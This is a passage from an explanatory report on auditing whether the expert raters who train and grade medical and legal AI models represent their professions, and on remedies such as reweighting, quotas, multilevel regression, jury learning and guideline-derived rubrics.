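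The test needs a small change for rubrics. Raters from each stratum can choose between whole answers without seeing the rubric, and the auditor can then check whether the rubric's scores rank the answers the same way. This could also reveal a criterion that the pool left out.

### Finding the decisions that depend on the mix

Finally, the auditor checks whether a different pool would change the model's advice. They retrain the reward model, varying the share of labels that comes from each stratum, and list the items on which the preferred answer changes.

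In the referral example, correcting the mix of raters would reverse the advice. If most raters in every stratum prefer the same answer, that answer will have a majority under any mix, so the developer can concentrate on the other items.

The auditor should also consider how serious each change is, since reversed advice about chest pain matters more than ten reversed preferences about tone. Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour, so the auditor should repeat the check on finished models if the developer can afford to train more than one. A smaller model may be a useful substitute, but it might not respond to the change as the full-sized one would.

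This check works only for recorded traits. If the outside sample still disagrees with the pool after the auditor matches the two groups by specialty and workplace, the cause is probably something nobody recorded.

### What documentation standards ask for

*Data statements* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) were an early proposal for a standard form describing annotators. Eckman and colleagues cite them among the calls to collect annotators' demographic traits. Data statements are voluntary, so developers can leave them out.

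*CrowdWorkSheets* is a more detailed voluntary framework. Díaz and colleagues wrote it for crowdsourced data, but most of its questions would also suit a pool of doctors or lawyers. They cover task wording, the choice of annotators, working conditions, the analysis of disagreements and dataset maintenance. For example, developers have to say how individual responses relate to the final labels, and whether a change in conditions or definitions could make the labels less useful. The second question matters in medicine, where a new guideline can make an old judgement wrong.

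The framework includes a question about whether the communities that a model may affect are represented in the pool, which is close to a question about the target population. But its questions cover statistics about the annotators only if the developer has them, and they don't cover label shares or a comparison with a register, so a developer could answer every question honestly and still not know whether the pool was skewed.

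Díaz and colleagues also ask developers whether some perspectives would be harmful to include, and how they screened them out. In their invented example, a project on toxic tweets excludes annotators who don't flag tweets that the researchers consider unambiguously toxic. A medical project might have good reason to exclude a doctor who dismisses women's reports of pain. But a developer could also use screening to exclude doctors who merely disagree about referrals, so an auditor should check who failed the screening and why.

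Díaz and Smith ask developers to state what qualifies their experts and what those experts contributed. In the papers they reviewed, they found only four instances of experts helping to formulate the problem. If expert feedback for today's models works the same way, raters usually judge answers against a goal that someone else set.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on data apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data for training, validation and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also take account of the geographical setting where people will use the system. By that standard, criteria containing Brazilian telephone numbers may be unsuitable for a system used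 in a Japanese hospital.

Article 10 lists annotation and labelling among the operations that developers must manage properly. It also requires them to examine biases that could affect health and safety, and to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This last duty comes closest to requiring developers to name a target population, but the article doesn't require the people who label the data to be representative of their profession. The groups of people it mentions are those on whom the developer intends the system to be used, such as patients.

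Recital 67, one of the Act's explanatory notes, goes slightly further. In the version published by the Future of Life Institute, it says that data sets "including the labels" should be sufficiently representative. A regulator could argue that labels from an unusual group of doctors don't meet this standard, but a recital only helps courts interpret the law and creates no duty of its own. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page adds that, where relevant, a developer's technical documentation must describe its labelling procedures and how it obtained and selected the data. These records would help an auditor, though the requirement doesn't specifically mention raters' traits or label shares.

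None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain systems for courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission must decide by August 2027 where it can relax the Act's requirements, including Article 10, for products where other EU laws provide at least as much protection. A general chatbot that answers health questions may not count as high-risk.

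The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI medical devices covers the *reference standard* (the answers that count as correct when a manufacturer tests a device) and the clinicians who set it. The guidance is a set of recommendations, so it can't by itself require a manufacturer to use a representative panel.

### Privacy

Auditing a pool by stratum requires information about its raters, and in a small pool a few traits can identify someone. HealthBench's 262 physicians covered 26 specialties and had practised in 60 countries, so there were 1,560 possible combinations of specialty and country. If a published table listed only one Kenyan neurologist, a colleague could probably recognise her. If the table also linked her to her ratings, an employer or a patient's lawyer might use them against her.

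Developers can collect raters' traits without publishing them for each person. Díaz and colleagues recommend telling annotators beforehand how the developer will store and publish their data, and taking extra care that nobody can identify them from it. An auditor still has to connect each rater's traits with that rater's judgements, and a code in place of the rater's name preserves that link. The auditor can work on the developer's computers and publish only results for groups above a minimum size. However, merging small groups to reach that size hides the countries with the fewest raters, which are often the ones readers most need to know about.

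European law is stricter about sensitive traits such as ethnicity, religion and health. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. A new provision, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a* page, has since replaced the one that paper analysed. It lets developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including anonymised data, would not work. Developers must limit access to the data, use measures such as replacing names with codes, and delete the data afterwards. They also may not pass it to other parties, which could prevent an outside auditor from receiving raters' individual records. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 keeping such use limited to what is strictly necessary, according to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint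 Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*.

These special restrictions don't cover a doctor's specialty, country of practice, type of workplace or years of experience. These details are still personal data, so ordinary privacy law applies, but a developer can begin an audit with them and leave out ethnicity and religion unless there is a specific reason to expect a difference. The comparison with an outside sample doesn't require asking anyone about their background. If randomly chosen doctors judge the same answers differently from the pool, the auditor has found a gap.

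## How a skewed pool could be corrected

A developer who finds a skewed pool in an audit can change how much each judgement counts (reweighting), recruit different raters, keep each group's judgements separate or rewrite the criteria. Reweighting is the cheapest because it uses labels the developer already has. The right weights depend on the target, and the examples here assume the developer wants to match the profession as it practises.

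### Reweighting the labels

Reward modelling usually assumes that each label is a random draw from the whole population, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains. *Post-stratification*, a standard tool in survey research, corrects for departures from that assumption after the data are in. The developer sorts raters into strata and gives every judgement in a stratum the same weight:

weight = stratum's share of the target population / stratum's share of the pool

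In the referral example, specialists supply 80% of the judgements but make up 30% of the profession. Each of their judgements gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375, and each community doctor's judgement gets 0.70 / 0.20, or 3.5. The weighted preference for "refer now" is then

0.8 × 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

This matches the profession, and the learned reward favours waiting again.

The pool share in the formula has to be a share of labels, because weights based on headcount don't correct for some raters supplying more judgements than others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises its data by averaging each annotator's results before averaging across annotators, so that prolific annotators don't dominate. These averages differed from those taken directly over all results by less than one point in every category, so heavy contributors don't always distort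 a result.

In training, the developer can multiply the loss on each judgement by its weight. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that weighting examples works for reward models trained on real human preferences. Its method sets the weights to suit a target dataset rather than to match population shares. A developer who has already paid for an outside sample of doctors could use their judgements as the target.

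Eckman and colleagues copy labels instead. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), scales the weights, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each label that many times. In the referral example, each community doctor's judgement would appear nine times and each specialist's once. Because of the rounding, specialists would account for 31% of the labels instead of 30%.

Either way, the result becomes less precise because it depends heavily on a few doctors. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many equally weighted raters would be as informative:

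effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 100 raters who each give one judgement, this is

(80 × 0.375 + 20 × 3.5)² / (80 × 0.375² + 20 × 3.5²) = 10,000 / 256.25 = 39

A pool of 12 specialists and 27 community doctors would have been about as informative. The 45% figure has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the developer still can't tell which reply most of the profession prefers. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 1,000 raters from the same source.

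Survey researchers often cap large weights to regain some precision, but this brings back part of the bias. If the developer capped the community doctors' weight at 2, the 100 raters would give as much precision as 54 equally weighted raters. The weighted share preferring referral would be 51%, and the model would go back to advising it.

### What the PAIR simulation found

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets. Annotators had already judged each tweet 15 times for offensive language and for hate speech. The researchers used 12 of these judgements to estimate how likely people were to object to each tweet. They then invented two types of annotator, each making up half of the population. Type A was less likely than average to object and type B more likely, by a margin the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points.

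In one skewed training set, every tweet had six labels from type A and three from type B. PAIR weighted type A labels at 0.75 and type B labels at 1.5. The researchers scaled these weights to 1 and 2, so each type B label appeared twice in the adjusted set. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the adjusted set, two skewed sets and a representative one.

For offensive language, the adjusted labels restored calibration almost to the level of the representative set. As the difference between the two types grew, calibration error increased for the models trained on skewed sets but not for the adjusted model. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, hardly differed between the sets. For hate speech, which was rare, PAIR brought no clear gain on the full set of tweets, but it seemed to help when the researchers repeated the experiment with only the tweets on which annotators were closely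 divided.

Eckman and colleagues simulated both types of annotator, and neither type represented professionals. The simulation was also close to a best case for reweighting, because type was the only systematic cause of disagreement and they knew every annotator's type. The skew was mild too. By Kish's formula, nine labels with weights of 1 and 2 count as eight equally weighted labels, a much smaller loss than from 100 to 39. Each dataset was generated only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

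### What weights can't repair

Weighting cannot correct for a group with no raters. All 86 physicians who checked the labels in *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, worked at hospitals in the top tier of China's accreditation system. A developer who wanted to represent all Chinese physicians would have no labels from smaller hospitals or village clinics to weight more heavily. The developer would need to recruit some of those doctors or say that the labels represent only top-tier hospitals.

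A nearly empty stratum is hardly better than an empty one. If a pool had 99 specialists and one community doctor, that doctor's judgement would get a weight of 70, and the 100 raters would have an effective sample size of about two.

Weighting also assumes that the community doctors who joined the pool resemble those who didn't. Suppose the ones who join are unusually relaxed about risk and prefer referral 30% of the time, while community doctors as a whole prefer it 50% of the time. The profession's true preference is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 59%. The weighted estimate is still 45%, which is 14 percentage points too low, while the unweighted 70% was only 11 points too high. Reweighting would have increased the error and reversed the advice. The developer would need a sample from outside the pool to detect this.

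A developer who wants feedback to reflect the best available practice might weight raters by skill instead of population share. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes this for clinicians who override a system's recommendations. It estimates each clinician's capability partly from how far their actions differ from the reward model's predictions. In a pool dominated by specialists, a community doctor could therefore look less capable because she follows a different norm, and her judgements would lose weight. The proposed method also includes a check on whether the actions clinicians preferred led to better outcomes. This would help to separate skill from conformity, at least where outcomes can show which action was better.

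### Recruiting by quota or from a register

With quotas, a developer sets the number of raters from each group before recruitment. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this with 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three work for Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants. They defined 22 groups by location, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chatted with two unnamed AI models at once and then chose the better one. The researchers collected between 1,848 and 2,636 of these comparisons in each group.

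The mix of ages affected the results. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older group. A pool of mostly young raters would have overrated it.

Quotas for professionals would cost far more. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, or a little over £2. The same 15 minutes would cost $50 at the rate for American physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Still, paying extra for scarce raters can cost less per effective rater than reweighting plentiful ones. Suppose a specialist costs $200 and a community doctor $400. The pool of 80 specialists and 20 community doctors costs $24,000 and counts as 39 raters after weighting, or about $615 for each. A pool of 30 specialists and 70 community doctors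 costs $34,000 and counts as 100, or $340 for each.

A developer may fill its quotas with whichever community doctors volunteer first, so quotas don't solve self-selection. Inviting doctors at random from a licensing register can reach those who have never heard of rating work, and it lets the developer count how many refuse. Most of the doctors invited to the 1998 prostate cancer survey replied, but rating AI answers for hours is a bigger commitment. There seems to be no published example of a developer recruiting expert raters this way.

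### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

A developer who adjusts a pool of doctors for specialty, region, workplace and age at once soon has hundreds of groups, or strata, many with only one or two raters. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) addresses this by first fitting a regression model that predicts judgements from raters' traits and pulls the estimates for small groups towards those for similar groups. The developer then uses the model to predict the judgements of each group in the profession and averages the predictions, weighting each by the group's share of the profession.

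Political scientists use MRP to estimate opinion in each American state from national polls. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reanalyses a well-known example by Kastellec, Lax and Phillips, who combined five 2004 polls on same-sex marriage. Their model used respondents' race, sex, age and education, and facts about their states, such as religious make-up. They adjusted its predictions with census data.

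A small example shows how MRP would treat a thin stratum of raters. Suppose only three raters work in rural clinics, and all three would wait. Simple post-stratification would put rural doctors' preference for referral at 0%. In a multilevel model, the weight given to a group's own average is approximately

n / (n + variance within groups / variance between groups)

If the variance within groups is 0.21 and groups typically differ by about 10 percentage points (a variance of 0.01), the three rural raters' own average gets a weight of 3 / (3 + 21), or 12.5%. The 30% average for all community doctors gets the remaining weight, so the estimate is 26%. With 100 rural raters, their own average would get 83% of the weight.

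The estimate is more stable, but it depends mostly on the assumption that rural doctors resemble other community doctors. MRP can even produce an estimate for a stratum with no raters. If a pool has urban community doctors and rural specialists but no rural community doctors, the model can add the effects of region and specialty. The pool has no data that could confirm that the effects add up this way.

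Petrova and colleagues applied a version of this method to preferences between AI models. They gave each model an overall score, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and then averaged the adjustments, weighting them by census share. Because the adjustments are added together, the method needs population shares only for each trait, not for every combination of traits. That would suit professions whose registers publish separate totals for specialty and region, but it would miss a norm found only in one combination, such as among rural surgeons.

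The nearest test with professionals lacks the population adjustment. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, had eight clinicians in American psychiatric care rate possible answers to 57 ambiguous questions about triage and documentation. Triage questions included whether to admit someone to hospital against their will. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences with a Bradley-Terry model that gives each rater two extra parameters:

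P(A over B, for rater a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(offset_a + slope_a × (r_A − r_B))))

The slope measures how sharply a rater separates good answers from bad ones, and the offset reflects other habits, such as how the rater breaks ties. Adjusting for these habits doesn't make eight clinicians representative of American psychiatry. Lamparth and colleagues warn against using their dataset for other health systems because everyone who wrote or rated the questions practised in the United States.

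### Keeping the groups apart

The methods above still reduce the raters' judgements to one score. A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each group, so that one predicts an 80% preference for referral among specialists and the other a 30% preference among community doctors. The developer can combine the predictions in any proportion and change it later without collecting new labels.

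Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested an early version in *Who Said What*, training a neural network on eye photographs that 31 doctors had graded for damage from diabetes. Two doctors agreed on a grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. The network predicted each doctor's grade separately, and a second round of training set the weight given to each prediction. This worked better than training on the doctors' average opinion. The researchers measured accuracy against reference grades that three retinal specialists had agreed on after discussion, and they didn't set the weights to match the makeup of the profession.

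In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) modelled every annotator in a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, so that developers could choose the mix of annotators whose judgments are used. A developer decides how many seats on a jury go to each group, and the system repeatedly fills those seats with modelled annotators and predicts their verdicts. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they gave non-White people 2.9 times as much representation as the dataset did. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' toxicity ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

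The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury affected the verdicts, but not whether the new verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues also describe a way to find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision, which would help an auditor find advice that depends on who is on the jury. For the referral question, a developer could seat three specialists and seven community doctors, but the modelled community doctors would still be based on the few who joined the pool.

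Information about who the raters are is often missing, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, so newer methods try to preserve disagreement without it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward models so that the share preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of the judgements favour referral, about seven in ten of the reward models should too. This reflects the pool accurately, but in the referral example the profession's share is 45%, so a developer would have to correct the labels before using this method.

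The same objection applies to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which infers the proportions of different groups directly from pairwise choices. At best, its method recovers the proportions among the people who supplied the labels. The paper also describes the underlying problem as ill-conditioned, which means small changes in the data can produce very different answers.

Modeling each annotator separately doesn't guarantee that an AI system will reflect minority views. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three ways of training on hate-speech labels, in which models learned to predict the majority label, the proportion of annotators who chose each label, or each annotator's label through a separate output. On posts where annotators disagreed about whether the text was hateful or merely offensive, the first two methods scored nearly the same, 0.595 and 0.605. The third method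 did worst on disputed posts overall. With all three methods, about 70% of the predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label.

One likely reason is that the third method averaged the annotators' outputs at the end, which can erase the differences it had learned. Another problem is that each annotator supplies few labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes early work that got the best results by sharing some information between annotators, much as a multilevel model does.

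*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the jury idea to language models whose users' values change over time. The researchers simulated the annotators and wrote their moral profiles by hand, so those profiles largely determined the answers that uniform groups chose. Jafari and colleagues proposed keeping each outlook's ratings separate, but they didn't train a model on those ratings to test the proposal.

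Even with a good model of each group, the developer has to decide what to tell the patient. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several goals, including adapting to a chosen perspective and giving each answer as often as a reference population would. It argues that developers must also state whose preferences define success. If the patient has time to think, a chatbot could explain that many specialists would refer them now and most community doctors would wait, but someone with crushing chest pain needs one clear instruction.

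### Changing the criteria

With rubrics, a developer can correct the criteria instead of the labels, as Hisada and colleagues did for Japan. Adapting penalty criteria to Japanese healthcare reduced unwarranted deductions on those criteria by 7.1 percentage points. They allotted half an hour of a specialist's time per case. At that rate, adapting all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would take 2,500 hours for each country, before any review by other physicians. The localised criteria would still be based on what the original pool of physicians considered important.

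Another option is to draw the criteria from clinical guidelines. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 92 questions and 1,691 criteria from a lung cancer guideline by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. They first gathered the studies the guideline cited, the studies those cited, and one more layer of references. For each question, a software agent defined the patients, treatments and outcomes, then searched this collection, prioritising guidelines over reviews and clinical trials. It turned the findings into criteria for what a good answer should contain and which errors it should avoid.

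Each criterion comes with citations, so readers can check where it came from, which is harder when criteria are based on a physician's unrecorded judgement. The method also needs little expert time once it is running, although Chen and colleagues say people still have to check the criteria for accuracy and safety.

The automated grading agreed with five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. This is good evidence that the software can apply the criteria, but it doesn't show that the clinicians would have chosen the same criteria or weighted them the same way.

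Guidelines also help least when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting, which is when the make-up of a rater pool matters most. Only seven of the 92 questions concern such cases, including how to manage a small lung nodule during pregnancy. Of the rest, 68 ask for facts or explanations and 17 ask for decisions that the evidence settles. The researchers left out invented cases for which they found no adequate evidence.

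The strongest objection to using guidelines is that the panels that write them can be skewed too. A guideline panel is a small group of experts, often from prestigious institutions, and the NCCN draws its panels largely from its member centres. If a panel on prostate cancer had many more urologists than radiation oncologists, its recommendations could reflect the urologists' preference for surgery, and so could every criterion based on them. Chen and colleagues included thoracic surgeons at a hospital in Beijing, but took their criteria from an American guideline. A developer can audit a panel in the same way as a pool of raters. Panels also review evidence before they decide, so guideline criteria suit a developer who wants the best available practice better than one who wants to match ordinary practice.

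### Which remedies have been tested with professionals

The table lists who supplied the judgements in the main tests of each remedy.

| Remedy | Tested with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copying underrepresented labels (Eckman and colleagues) | Simulated annotator types, based on real labels for tweets | Lower precision |
| Quotas and a multilevel model (Petrova and colleagues) | Members of the public on a paid platform | Recruiting enough people in every stratum |
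| Separate models of raters (Guan and colleagues) | 31 doctors, without population weights | Many labels from each doctor |
| Jury learning (Gordon and colleagues) | Annotators of online comments | Many labels and recorded traits for each annotator |
| Localised rubrics (Hisada and colleagues) | Eight Japanese physicians | Hours of specialist work for each country |
| Guideline criteria (Chen and colleagues) | Five senior clinicians, who checked the grading | A suitable guideline and expert checks |

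None of these tests adjusted a pool of professionals to match its profession and then checked the result against professionals outside the pool. Repeating the PAIR experiment with real experts would be a cheaper first step. Researchers could take a dataset with plenty of labels from two groups of doctors, discard most of one group's labels, apply the weights and see whether the reward model recovers the preferences it learned from the full set. JudgmentBench could support a small version, since its researchers know which of the 51 lawyers came from large firms. The experiment would show how much reweighting reduces precision when the disagreements are real. Finding out whether the lawyers who took part resemble those who never joined would still require inviting lawyers at random from a register.
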